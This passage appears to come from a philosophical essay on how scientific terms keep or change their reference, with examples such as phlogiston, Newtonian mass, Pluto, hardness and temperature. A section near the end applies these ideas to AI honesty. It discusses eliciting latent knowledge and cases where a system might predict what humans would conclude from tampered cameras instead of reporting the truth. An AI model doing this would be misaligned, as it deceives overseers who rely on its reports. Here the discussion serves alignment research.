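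Psillos reaches the opposite verdict about the luminiferous ether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Córdoba (2010), in *¿Desarrollo progresivo de la ciencia sin continuidad referencial?*, sets out Psillos's conditions for two terms to refer to the same thing. Their supposed referents must play the same causal role, and the causal descriptions must pick out the same constitutive properties. Psillos holds that "luminiferous ether" and "electromagnetic field" meet these conditions. But many physicists thought of the ether as a material medium with mechanical properties, which the electromagnetic field is not. If $D$ includes these mechanical properties, "ether" refers to nothing, like "phlogiston".

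Psillos recognises that deciding how much to put into $D$ is the most serious problem for his theory. If $D$ contains too much, nothing will fit it once the theory changes, and if it contains too little, "phlogiston" will refer to oxygen again. He answers that scientists generally take care to attach enough descriptions to a term to pick out its referent, but not so many that the term loses that referent when the theory changes. Hao replies that scientists firmly attached several properties to the electron that it turned out not to have.

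Hao's solution is to include the details of the experiment in the description. According to present physics, an early cloud chamber (a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks) interacted with electrons, whatever its users believed about them. The solution seems good for terms such as "electron", but Hao intends it only for things that nobody can observe directly, so it does not apply to "planet".

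Córdoba argues that even if the mixed theory is correct, science can make progress without its terms keeping the same referents. Her example is August Weismann's 1892 theory of heredity, which explained inheritance by a substance he called germ-plasm.

### Priestley's "dephlogisticated air"

In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he judged five or six times better than ordinary air for breathing and burning. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he believed it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more of it from a burning object. We now know the gas was oxygen, but if phlogiston does not exist, the description "air with its phlogiston removed" does not apply to anything.

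Philip Kitcher argues that "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen on some occasions and to nothing on others. When Priestley described how it felt to breathe dephlogisticated air, he was talking about the gas he had collected, so he referred to oxygen and could say true things about it. When he used the expression for whatever substance remains after phlogiston leaves the air, it referred to nothing. Someone translating Priestley's papers into modern terms therefore cannot replace every "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen".

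Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, sets out the general theory. Each utterance of a term has an initiating event, in which somebody either was in causal contact with a thing or intended to refer to whatever fits a description. The term's reference potential is the set of events that can initiate its utterances for a speaker or community. Conceptual change is a change in this set. Scientists can add and drop initiating events one at a time until the old and new sets have nothing in common, without any sudden break.

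Kitcher thinks scientists usually want to refer to what others refer to, to a natural kind (a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone has noticed it), and to something they can specify. These aims can conflict. When a chemist's description turns out not to fit any natural kind, the chemist will drop it if they mainly wanted to name a natural kind, but keep it if they mainly wanted to refer to something they could specify. To work out what an utterance referred to, a historian looks for the reference that best explains why the speaker said it, assuming that the speaker's beliefs and desires relate to the world much as other people's do.

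Psillos objects that this method cannot separate Priestley's two uses. Priestley believed that the gas he had collected was the gas his theory described, so he had no reason to intend one rather than the other. He would have made the same statements either way. Brigandt (2005), in *An Alternative to Kitcher's Theory of Conceptual Progress*, makes the related objection that Kitcher gives no criterion for distinguishing beliefs that fix a term's referent from mere beliefs about that referent, though he needs one.

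Brigandt's main example is "gene". On Kitcher's account, geneticists were talking about pieces of chromosome from the beginning, even those who doubted that genes lay on chromosomes, but which pieces they meant varied from one use of the word to another. Kitcher's examples are Alfred Sturtevant's 1913 description of genes as segments that an exchange cannot split, George Beadle's 1941 hypothesis that each gene controls one enzyme, and the test that Seymour Benzer had spelled out by 1957, each of which picks out something different. Brigandt asks why these should count as ways of fixing the reference of "gene", and not just as hypotheses about genes, some of them false.

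Brigandt proposes to identify a concept by the inferences and explanations it supports. On his view, moving from the classical to the molecular concept of the gene was progress because the molecular concept supports kinds of explanation that the classical one could not. The classical concept survives in population genetics, so biologists now use one word for two concepts. Brigandt's account explains better than Kitcher's why biologists wanted a new concept. It is less helpful for deciding whether an old sentence about genes was true, because that requires knowing what "gene" referred to, and Brigandt treats reference as secondary.

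### Two candidates for "mass"

Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) deals with a term, Newton's "mass", that has too many possible referents. Newton's physics implies that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass is the same for all observers, however fast they move relative to it. According to relativity, no single quantity makes both claims true. Relativistic mass makes the first true, but its value depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. Rest mass is the same for all observers but gives the wrong momentum. At 80% of the speed of light, rest mass times velocity is only 60% of the true momentum.

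Nothing in the way Newton's followers used the word "mass" decisively favours either rest mass or relativistic mass. The two are almost equal at the speeds Newtonians knew about, and differ by only about five parts in a billion for a body moving as fast as the Earth goes round the Sun. Field therefore holds that "mass" before Einstein did not determinately refer to either quantity, but partially denoted both.

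To find out whether an old sentence is true, Field assigns each partial referent to the term in turn. The sentence is true if every assignment makes it true, and false if every assignment makes it false. If the results differ, there is no fact about whether it is true.

| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Indeterminate |
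| Mass is the same in every frame | True | False | Indeterminate |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same in every frame | False | False | False |
| The Earth has less mass than the Sun | True | True | True |

The conjunction is false because "mass" must have the same referent throughout the sentence, and each possible referent makes one half false. So a Newtonian who asserted both halves said something false, even though neither half is false by itself. The sentence about the Earth and the Sun, which Weber also uses, shows that a Newtonian could still say true things about mass.

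In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), Field applies the same idea to "heavier than" as people used it before Newton, when nobody distinguished mass from weight. Suppose a ten-kilogram rock is on the Moon and a five-kilogram rock is on the Earth. The Moon rock has more mass but weighs less, because gravity on the Moon is about a sixth as strong. In the old sense of "heavier", there is no fact about which rock is heavier. If both rocks are on the Earth, the ten-kilogram one is heavier in either sense.

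Christina McLeish argued in 2006 that Field's rule counts too few statements in old science as true. On her version, a sentence containing a partially referring term is true if at least one assignment makes it true. She also allows an assignment on which the term refers to nothing. "Dephlogisticated air supports breathing" is then true because the term refers to oxygen on one assignment. "Dephlogisticated air does not exist" is also true, because the term refers to nothing on another, though no single assignment makes both sentences true.

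Under McLeish's rule, both Newtonian sentences about mass are true but their conjunction is not. This is a serious problem for anyone reasoning from old texts, because joining two true sentences from a book with "and" may not produce a true one. Landig (2014), in *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds*, objects that McLeish cannot distinguish descriptions that fix a term's reference from descriptions that merely go with it, and that past theories therefore come out true a priori. Weber worries that almost any abandoned term, including "gemmules", Darwin's word for what he thought carried inheritance, could partially refer to something.

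Field's rule seems safer for "mass", because it leaves room for disagreement exactly where the two quantities differ. Someone still has to choose which candidates to include, and that choice is harder for "planet".

### Decision and discovery

Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2003) that when scientists seem to have discovered what an old term covered, they have often decided it. He thinks that before zoologists settled on a modern classification, the ordinary use of "fish" did not determine whether whales were fish. Zoologists learned a great deal about whales, but they then chose to use "fish" in a way that excluded them, and could have chosen to include them without being wrong about whales.

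LaPorte also uses the example of jade. Chinese craftsmen had carved the mineral nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of a different mineral, jadeite, began to arrive from Burma in the eighteenth century. On LaPorte's account, the craftsmen could tell that jadeite was different and came to count it as jade anyway. If "jade" had referred to whatever shared the inner structure of the old samples, they would have been wrong to count jadeite as jade.

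The causal theorist can reply that people may disagree about a classification, or vote on it, even when a correct answer already exists. Weber makes this point about the platypus, which British naturalists at first struggled to classify. They may have disagreed because no fact settled whether it was a mammal, or only because they did not yet know the fact. To show that scientists decided the answer rather than discovered it, we need evidence that their earlier use of the term and everything they later learned were compatible with more than one answer.

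### Was Pluto ever a planet?

On the descriptivist theory, the answer depends on what astronomers associated with "planet" between 1930 and 2006. They expected a new planet beyond Neptune to be massive, and early estimates gave Pluto about the mass of the Earth, but its mass is only about 0.2% of the Earth's. If the description required a mass near the early estimates, Pluto never was a planet (and neither was Mercury, with about 6% of the Earth's mass). If it required only a round body that orbits the Sun, Pluto was a planet. Astronomers had no official rule to settle which description was right.

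The causal theory needs samples, and the obvious ones for "planet" are Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Unlike samples of water, they do not share an inner structure, since Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium and Mercury is mostly iron and rock. They all orbit the Sun, are nearly round and have cleared their orbits, so the qua problem returns. Textbooks were wrong about Pluto for 76 years if "planet" named bodies that clear their orbits, but they were right if it named round bodies that orbit the Sun, and Pluto is still a planet in that sense. Counting Pluto as one of the samples from 1930 onwards would rule out the first answer, but only by assuming that Pluto belongs.

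Psillos's theory works better for "Planet X", Percival Lowell's name for an unseen body that he thought was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. The search for it led to Pluto, but Pluto is far too light to have had that effect. The supposed disturbance disappeared when astronomers used the better figure for Neptune's mass from Voyager 2's 1989 flyby. "Planet X" therefore refers to nothing, much like "phlogiston", while "Pluto" refers to the body that Clyde Tombaugh found on his photographs. This does not settle whether Pluto was a planet, because a description such as "makes a moving light in the sky by reflecting sunlight as it orbits the Sun" fits Pluto but also Ceres and many comets.

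Kitcher would look at who was speaking. A teacher in 1990 who recited the nine planets intended to follow common usage, so "Pluto is a planet" was true in the classroom. Alan Stern, who now uses his own definition, also speaks truly in his sense when he says that Pluto is a planet. The answer is less clear for an astronomer who meant to refer to a natural kind and assumed that the usual list matched it, because those two intentions may have picked out different bodies. Psillos found the same difficulty in Priestley's case.

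Field's method gives a precise answer once someone has chosen the candidates. Suppose "planet" in 1990 partially denoted bodies that have cleared their orbits around the Sun and round bodies that orbit the Sun. "Jupiter is a planet" is true on both assignments, and "Pluto is a planet" is indeterminate. "There are nine planets" is false on both, because the first assignment gives eight planets and the second gives at least thirteen. The second adds the five recognised dwarf planets, which all existed in 1990, although nobody had yet discovered Eris, Haumea or Makemake. To make the textbook right, one has to include a candidate such as "body that orbits the Sun and is at least as wide as Pluto", which gives nine among the known bodies. The candidate has to use width rather than mass because Eris is slightly narrower than Pluto but has more mass. Astronomers in 1990 probably did not mean that,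 although they may have meant nothing more than the nine bodies on the list.

The events of August 2006 support LaPorte's view that astronomers made a decision. The first draft of the definition counted Pluto as a planet and the version adopted days later did not, yet nobody had learned anything new about Pluto in between. Margot and colleagues' calculations show a large gap between the eight planets and everything else, so there was a good scientific reason for the choice. But the round bodies also form a real group, and astronomers could have used "planet" for either group without contradicting the evidence.

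LaPorte's account fits Eris better than Pluto. When astronomers announced Eris in 2005, it was unclear from their past use of "planet" whether the word applied to it, and the vote settled the question. Pluto had usually been listed as a planet since 1930, although some astronomers had doubts. If that usage was firm enough to make "Pluto is a planet" true in 1990, then the vote changed what the word covered, and textbooks from before the vote were correct to call Pluto a planet.

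## Does learning more change what a question means?

Kitcher had no test for separating the beliefs that fix what a scientific term refers to from other beliefs about the same thing. Meaning holists think no such test exists, because they hold that a term's meaning depends on its links to all or most of what a speaker believes. On this view, everything an astronomer learns about planets changes what the astronomer means by "planet", if only slightly. If the holists are right, a system that keeps learning can't answer the same question twice, even if the user repeats the same words.

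### Quine's argument

Many holists start from Willard Van Orman Quine's 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". Quine argued that an observation tests a whole body of theory, never a single sentence by itself. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers could have rejected Newton's law of gravity, the old measurements or the assumption that they knew all the planets. Anyone who also thinks that a sentence's meaning consists in the observations that would confirm or refute it must conclude that a single sentence has no meaning of its own.

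Few philosophers still accept that account of meaning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out a more general argument. The inference from "squirrel" to "animal" seems to be part of what "squirrel" means, while the inference to "common in London parks" does not. Quine denied that any principled line separates truths of meaning from truths of fact. If he is right, and some of a word's inferences belong to its meaning, then all of them do. These inferences connect "squirrel" to "animal", "koala" and "Australia", and eventually to every word in the language.

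Atomists avoid this conclusion by denying that inferences are part of meaning at all. They usually favour a causal theory of reference, which is hard to extend to words like "of" and "unless". Molecularists count only a few inferences as part of a word's meaning. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block suggests that a molecularist might define "chase" as "try to catch". To answer Quine, molecularists still have to explain what separates these inferences from the rest.

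### Kuhn and Feyerabend

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both claimed that "mass", "time" and "space" changed their meanings between Newton and Einstein. According to Kuukkanen's *Meaning Change in the Context of Thomas S. Kuhn's Philosophy* (2006), they reached this claim separately. Feyerabend had worked with the logical empiricists, who had already conceded that some terms get their meaning from their place in a theory. If theory also shapes what scientists observe, then every scientific term gets its meaning this way. Kuhn started from old texts. In Ptolemy's astronomy, "earth" meant, among other things, something fixed at the centre of the universe, so Copernicus could not say that the Earth moves without changing what the word meant.

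Kuhn and Feyerabend called such theories incommensurable, meaning that they have no common language in which to compare them claim by claim. On this view, "Does mass increase with speed?" would not be a single question that Newton and Einstein answered differently. Kuhn's idea covered changes in the meaning of words, and also in which problems scientists try to solve and how they perceive the world. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* stresses that on his account scientists keep many of their instruments and much of their vocabulary through a revolution, and that only small parts of the two theories are incommensurable.

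One reply comes from causal theories of reference, on which two theories can be about the same thing even if their supporters describe it differently. Another objection, from Donald Davidson, is that we can say how two points of view differ only if we can describe both in a common system, which makes them comparable. Kuhn, for example, explained Ptolemy's "earth" to modern readers in ordinary English. He later answered that explaining an old word in a paragraph is different from having a modern word that translates it. That seems right, and it makes incommensurability much less alarming, because a modern reader can still understand and answer a question asked in Ptolemy's sense.

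### Nobody would ever change their mind

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism makes meaning far too unstable. Suppose someone stops believing that dogs are good pets. If all of a person's beliefs fix the meanings of their words, this person now means something different by "dogs" and "pets". They have not changed their mind, because there is no single claim that they used to accept and now reject. Two people who seem to disagree about dogs would also be talking about different things. They could mean the same thing only if they shared every belief, and then they would have nothing to tell each other. Similarly, a question could have the same meaning for a user and in a world model only if the user already believed everything in the answer.

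Many holists reply that meanings only need to be similar. Two people who agree on most things about cats mean nearly the same by "cat", and this is enough for conversation. The reply works less well for "Omaha" when one speaker grew up there and the other knows only the name. Fodor and Lepore also object that the reply is circular. To count "cats are mammals" as a shared belief, a holist has to assume that both people mean the same by "mammal", which holism doesn't allow.

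Ned Block and others break the circle by dividing meaning into a word's reference and the inferences people draw with it. The inferences can vary while the reference stays fixed, and two people share a belief if their sentences are true under the same conditions. But this requires reference to be stable, so the difficulties over "mass" and "planet" apply here too. Another reply is that only a few beliefs matter in any one conversation. Someone who offers sugar with coffee needs the guest to know that sugar is sweet, but not anything about sugarcane. This helps explain everyday communication, but it helps less when two people disagree about the belief that matters.

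The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* describes what may be the best reply. All of a person's beliefs can help fix a word's meaning without every change in belief changing that meaning, because many different sets of beliefs may fix the same one. Similarly, every vote counts towards an election result, but most single votes could change without changing the winner. On this view, learning that the Seattle Zoo has four elephants doesn't change what "elephant" means. A holist who accepts this still has to say how much a person's beliefs can change before the meaning changes too.

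One can also privilege a core set of beliefs and treat the others as ordinary claims. Quine's argument is less of a problem for someone who chooses this core and writes it down than for someone who expects to find it already marked out in the language.

### Defining a term by its role

Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician, suggested a way to do this in 1929, and the American philosopher David Lewis turned it into a general method of definition in 1970. The Ramsey-Lewis method defines a new term by the role a theory gives it, using only words people already understand.

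Neptune makes a convenient example. Before anyone had identified it through a telescope, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred its existence from the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. His theory, $T(\text{Neptune})$, had roughly four parts:

- Neptune orbits the Sun outside the orbit of Uranus.
- Neptune's gravity causes the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.
- Neptune is on average about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.
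- Neptune has more than 30 times the mass of the Earth.

The next step is to replace the new word with a variable and claim that something fits the description:

$$\exists x\; T(x)$$

This is the Ramsey sentence. It makes all of the theory's factual claims without using the word "Neptune", and observation can show that it is false. Lewis then defines the name:

$$\text{Neptune} = \text{the one } x \text{ such that } T(x)$$

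The definition alone implies nothing about the sky. The method separates meaning from fact for this word because somebody decided which sentences would define it. If a theory introduces several terms together, as Newton's does with "mass" and "force", each term gets its own variable and the definitions have to be solved together, like simultaneous equations. This avoids defining "mass" and "force" in terms of each other.

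In September 1846 Johann Galle found a planet within about a degree of the predicted place. It turned out to be only about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, with about 17 times the Earth's mass. On a strict reading, nothing fits $T$, so Neptune does not exist. Lewis therefore allowed a term to name whatever comes closest to fitting the theory, if it comes close enough. Galle's planet satisfies only two of the four parts, but counting them won't settle whether it is close enough. Most people would give the most weight to its effect on Uranus. But in 1847 the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce argued that Galle's planet was not the predicted one and that its discovery was a happy accident.

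Le Verrier tried the same approach in 1859, when he attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to unseen matter closer to the Sun. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan. The name "Vulcan" refers to nothing, because no object there comes close to matching the description, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit without one.

Whether learning changes the meaning of "Neptune" depends on which theory goes into the definition. If it is the theory of 1846, the later discovery of Neptune's rings is a new fact about the same planet. If the definition always uses the latest theory, every discovery changes the definition and the holist's problem returns. The method also assumes that words such as "gravity" and "mass" have settled meanings, and Kuhn would have objected that Einstein changed those too.

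### Learning with a fixed set of propositions

Bayesian updating avoids the problem by construction. Suppose an astronomer in 1845 gave a 10% probability to an unseen planet beyond Uranus, and thought the irregularities 20 times as likely if it existed. Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 69%:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)} = \frac{20 \times 0.1}{20 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.69$$

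The hypothesis $h$ is the same set of possible worlds before and after the new evidence. The evidence changes the probability of each world, but not which worlds make $h$ true, so the astronomer has changed their mind about the same claim.

This works only if the agent starts with the right possibilities. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a Bayesian agent learns by ruling out models, so it has to begin with a space of models large enough to cover many ways the world might be. It can't assign probability to a theory it can't express.

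LawZero's safety case for the Predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), allows a very large space of causal models, written in words, mathematics or code of any length, and requires that at least one be correct. It fixes the set of statements and the prior before any data come in, so in this idealised account learning cannot change what a statement means. But each causal model gives only the causes and effects of the variables. A model in which the Sun orbits the Earth and one in which the Earth orbits the Sun both contain a variable named "The Earth is a planet", and the shared name does not guarantee that the variable means the same thing in both.

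### Semantic anchoring

A trained network has to learn the meaning of each variable from data. Bengio and colleagues expect this to happen through a process they call semantic anchoring. A variable for an unobserved fact helps to explain many records, including measurements, paraphrases, translations and what different people have said about it. The variable must also fit with the statements that imply or contradict it. A network that gave a sentence a private meaning would have to explain all these records separately, which would take a longer description. Training favours shorter descriptions, so the network should learn the ordinary meaning.

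The argument supports Bengio and colleagues' assumption that the Predictor will have semantic coverage. They grant that skill with language does not guarantee such coverage. They say the variable's "role in the surrounding network of constraints" fixes its intended meaning. This resembles the Ramsey-Lewis method, except that the role comes from the whole body of evidence instead of a short theory that somebody chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a similar idea, that a word's meaning lies in its pattern of use across a body of text, among the theories that lead to holism.

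Semantic anchoring is a good reason to expect that "planet" will not come to mean "teapot", but a weaker reason to expect the network to separate two senses that real communities have used. Suppose a second sense of "planet" takes 200 bits to describe and shortens the description of each old text that counts Pluto as a planet by 2 bits. Learning both senses then shortens the total description only if there are more than 100 such texts. "Planet" has far more than that, but for a technical term with 20 surviving texts, treating the old authors as mistaken would give a shorter description.

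Retraining could also change what a statement means. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, so a Predictor can learn from later observations only through a new run on a larger one. A Predictor trained on texts up to the end of 2005 would probably give "Pluto is a planet" a probability near 1, while one trained on texts up to 2026 would probably give it a probability near 0. Both would have learned the variable's role correctly from their own data. The risk comes from new texts that use a word differently. Most new data should leave meanings unchanged, because many bodies of evidence can fix the same meaning. For example, another thousand measurements of Pluto's diameter would not change what "planet" means.

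Besides the comparisons of paraphrases, translations, entailments and contradictions, Bengio and colleagues propose three tests:

- Inspect the explanations that the Explainer proposes, and check whether answers about a claim fit with answers about who has asserted it.
- Compare pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask if something is true or if somebody said it.

- Ask directly about kinds of facts that appear in the training data mostly as people's claims.

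Together, the tests should catch a variable whose meaning no longer matches that of related variables. The Predictor trained up to 2026 would pass them all, because "planet", its paraphrases and its translations changed meaning together. Comparing the two Predictors would reveal more. If they agree about Pluto's size, shape and orbit but disagree about whether it is a planet, the meaning of "planet" has probably changed.

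### When the thing asked about has disappeared

A new theory can also leave out the thing a question was about. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace its ontology, the set of things and states in its model, with a quantum one that may not mention atoms. The goal is no longer well defined, which De Blanc calls an ontological crisis. A question about atoms would stop being well defined for the same reason.

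He proposes finding a map $\phi$ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If $U$ gives the value of each old state, $U(\phi(s))$ gives the value of a new state $s$. If the map returns probabilities instead of a single state, the agent takes the expected value. To choose the map, his program looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

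De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map his program found matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. Under this map, the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

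The map handles a question about the inner cells less well. If the agent is in the middle of the five cells and someone asks whether it is in the second of four, the map gives a probability of about 0.5, even if the agent knows exactly where it is. No further observation would improve the answer. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models with the same sensors and actions, and it becomes impractical for large ones.

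In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) discuss a related problem in systems that predict what cameras will show. Somebody could tamper with a camera so that the picture looks fine while something terrible happens. The system's model may contain the truth, but people need a way to get it out. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. A system trained on human feedback might learn to translate its model into human terms, or it might only learn to predict what a human would conclude from the pictures. The more the two models differ (the problem of ontology mismatch), the more complicated the translation becomes, and the more training may favour imitating the human.

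*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets the mismatch aside by giving every variable a unique name that questions can use. It still proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. The result also covers systems without goals, such as the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues try to reduce the mismatch by making the Predictor reason through statements in ordinary language, so that its explanations use words people know. They acknowledge that the network might still hold beliefs that no statement can express.

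### Natural latents

Sometimes it is possible to prove that an old concept will survive in a new model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, by different latent variables, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses. The theorem assumes that:

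- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations.
- Each latent variable accounts for everything that links the two observations, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once its value is known (mediation).

Alice then has her guarantee if and only if anyone could work out $\Lambda_A$ from either observation alone (redundancy):

$$\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The guarantee holds because $\Lambda_B$ contains all the information that the two observations share, which includes $\Lambda_A$. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent variable, and Alice's variable must be recoverable from each.

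Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately, but the theorem allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, and the remaining uncertainty about one given the other averages 0.058 bits, out of a maximum of one bit. It follows that the coin's bias determines either result to within about 0.12 bits.

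Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature can be estimated from any moderately large portion of the gas, and once it is known, distant portions are nearly independent. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent. If its quantum model makes the same predictions as its old model about two portions of gas, and fully explains the link between them, then the quantum model must contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if it doesn't represent atoms.

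Newton's "mass" illustrates the limits of the theorem's guarantee. Newton's physics and relativity make almost the same predictions for slow bodies, so a Newtonian concept that meets the theorem's conditions there should carry over approximately. Their predictions differ for particles near the speed of light, and the theorem guarantees nothing there. It also guarantees only that a translation exists. Somebody still has to find it and work out which words name which latent variables.

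"Planet" is a harder case than "temperature". Astronomers can work out Pluto's mass from the orbit of its largest moon or from a passing spacecraft's path, so its mass is a good candidate for a natural latent. Neither measurement is enough to determine whether Pluto was a planet in the 1990 sense, because that also depends on how astronomers used the word then. A new model of the solar system could therefore preserve everything known about Pluto's mass and orbit and still lack the information needed to answer the old question.

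## What happens when a concept is applied beyond the conditions it was made for?

Many scientific words work well for one sort of material and are then extended to another. After a few such extensions, they track a different property from the one they started with, even though nobody decided to redefine them. Temperature has a similar history. Anyone can work out the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any large enough portion of it, so the concept seemed able to survive a change of theory. But physicists also speak of the temperature of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field, and even of a single atom, where that check isn't available.

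### Wilson's patches

The philosopher Mark Wilson describes this process in his 2006 book *Wandering Significance*. He rejects what he calls the classical picture of concepts, in which a word has a fixed content that ties it to the same property wherever people use it. De Benedetto (2021) explains in *Taming conceptual wanderings* that Wilson divides a word's use into patches. Each patch is a small local theory with its own vocabulary, domain, rules of inference, boundaries and principles for exchanging information with neighbouring patches. Connected patches form a façade, which Wilson compares to an atlas. Every map in an atlas distorts the Earth in its own way, and none is the original from which the others derive.

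Brandom (2007), in *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, gives the example of "weight", which can mean mass or the pull of gravity. Neither sense explains why we call astronauts in orbit weightless. They keep their mass, and gravity at the International Space Station is still about 90% as strong as on the ground.

Wilson calls the shift from one property to another "property dragging". People who work with a new material look for a practical way to test it, and the word comes to refer to whatever property the test measures, often without anyone noticing. Wilson thinks this happens because the everyday world is too complicated to describe in full, not because people are careless. Scientists simplify it differently in different places and adapt their words to each simplification.

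### Three ways to test hardness

In ordinary life, a thing is hard if it resists when we press, squeeze or scratch it. Mineralogists made this more precise with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Metalworkers use the Brinell and Rockwell tests, which press a ball or cone into the metal and measure the dent. Other instruments fire or drop a small hammer onto the surface and measure the rebound. Lisa Mol, who studies the weathering of rock, describes scratch tests and rebound devices as ways to map the hardness of a rock face.

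These tests can rank the same materials differently. Mild steel easily scratches rubber, but a small hammer bounces higher off a springy block of rubber than off mild steel, because the steel absorbs energy as it dents. Rubber is therefore softer than steel by scratching and harder by rebound. Indentation gives both answers. A ball sinks further into the rubber while someone is pressing it, but leaves a permanent dent only in the steel. (Engineers know this, and use rebound to compare only materials that are about equally springy.)

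The disagreement is more troublesome when several tests suit the same material. Brandom points out that someone can approach a material of intermediate brittleness from the ceramics side, using scratch tests, or from the plastics side, using compression tests. The two approaches may rank a pair of samples differently, and then there may be no fact about which is harder.

### Haueis's conditions

The philosopher Philipp Haueis turned Wilson's idea into a general account of scientific concepts. A patch, for him, is a use of a term with its own technique, scale, domain and target property. Novick and Haueis (2023), in *Patchworks and operations*, apply this to three patches of "hardness", all at the scale of ordinary objects:

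| Technique | Target property | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Brinell or Rockwell indenter | Resistance to permanent denting, given by yield strength | Metals |
| Durometer | Resistance to elastic squeezing, given by Young's modulus | Plastics and rubber |
| Dry sand wear test | Resistance to abrasion, given by wear rate | Blades and other parts that wear down |

Technicians can calibrate an indenter and a durometer to give consistent hardness values for nylon. Calibration cannot reconcile an indentation test with a sand wear test, because resistance to denting and resistance to wear are different properties. The two tests agree about a knife made of chrome carbide but disagree about one made of tool steel.

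Some philosophers would take this to show that "hardness" is several concepts. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who had to invent new gauges for pressures that destroyed the old ones, tied the meaning of a quantity to the operations for measuring it. Taken strictly, his view implies that every new instrument introduces a new concept. Novick and Haueis think the patches are united by a general reasoning strategy, a set of steps that researchers can carry out with different techniques. For hardness, the steps are to find a measurable form of resistance to mechanical interference and then assign values to it.

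Not every patchwork is acceptable. Haueis (2021), in *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts*, sets three conditions for a legitimate one:

- The techniques give reliable results.
- Each domain is homogeneous.
- The target properties matter for describing, classifying or explaining how the things in the domain behave.

"Hardness" seems to meet all three, but "cortical column", a term from neuroscience, proved harder to extend. In 1955 Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes vertically into the brains of cats and found that the cells along a track responded to the same kind of touch. He suggested that such columns of cells were the basic units of the cortex, and other researchers extended the term to vision and to larger structures. Gouvêa and Brigandt report in *Conceptual Change* that some of the techniques proved unreliable in new brain areas, and that some of the properties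 varied too much or had no bearing on what researchers wanted to explain.

A term can meet all of Haueis's conditions for being respectable even if some questions that contain it have more than one answer. "Hardness", for example, can meet them all, and yet "Is this knife harder than that one?" still has two answers.

### Temperature from thermometers to entropy

People measured temperature long before they had a good theory of it. A thermometer works because it comes to the same temperature as whatever it touches and is too small to change that temperature much. Mercury boils at 357°C, so measuring higher temperatures requires another method. In the 1780s the English potter Josiah Wedgwood used pieces of clay, which shrink permanently in a kiln, and calculated that cast iron melts at nearly 10,000°C, though it actually melts at about 1,200°C.

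Novick and Haueis discuss two conditions that the philosopher Hasok Chang sets for a term to keep its meaning across instruments. The instruments' readings must agree where their ranges overlap, and the usual causes must still have their usual effects, so that heating raises both readings. More heat did raise the reading on Wedgwood's scale, but his numbers disagreed badly with those from other instruments used to measure very hot things.

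Physicists later defined temperature without reference to any instrument. Let $\omega(E)$ be the number of microscopic states a body can be in when its energy is close to $E$. The body's entropy $S$ and temperature $T$ are then

$$S = k \ln \omega(E), \qquad \frac{1}{T} = \frac{dS}{dE}$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. If a little energy $dE$ passes from body 1 to body 2, their total entropy changes by

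$$\left(\frac{1}{T_2} - \frac{1}{T_1}\right) dE$$

Total entropy tends to rise, so energy flows towards the body with the larger value of $1/T$. For a gas, more energy always means more available states, so $T$ is positive and matches the reading on a good thermometer.

### Hotter than infinitely hot

Some systems have a maximum energy. Suppose $N$ atomic nuclei sit in a magnetic field and each can be in a lower level or in an upper one, which has $\varepsilon$ more energy. If $n$ of them are in the upper level, raising one more multiplies the number of possible arrangements by about $(N-n)/n$, so

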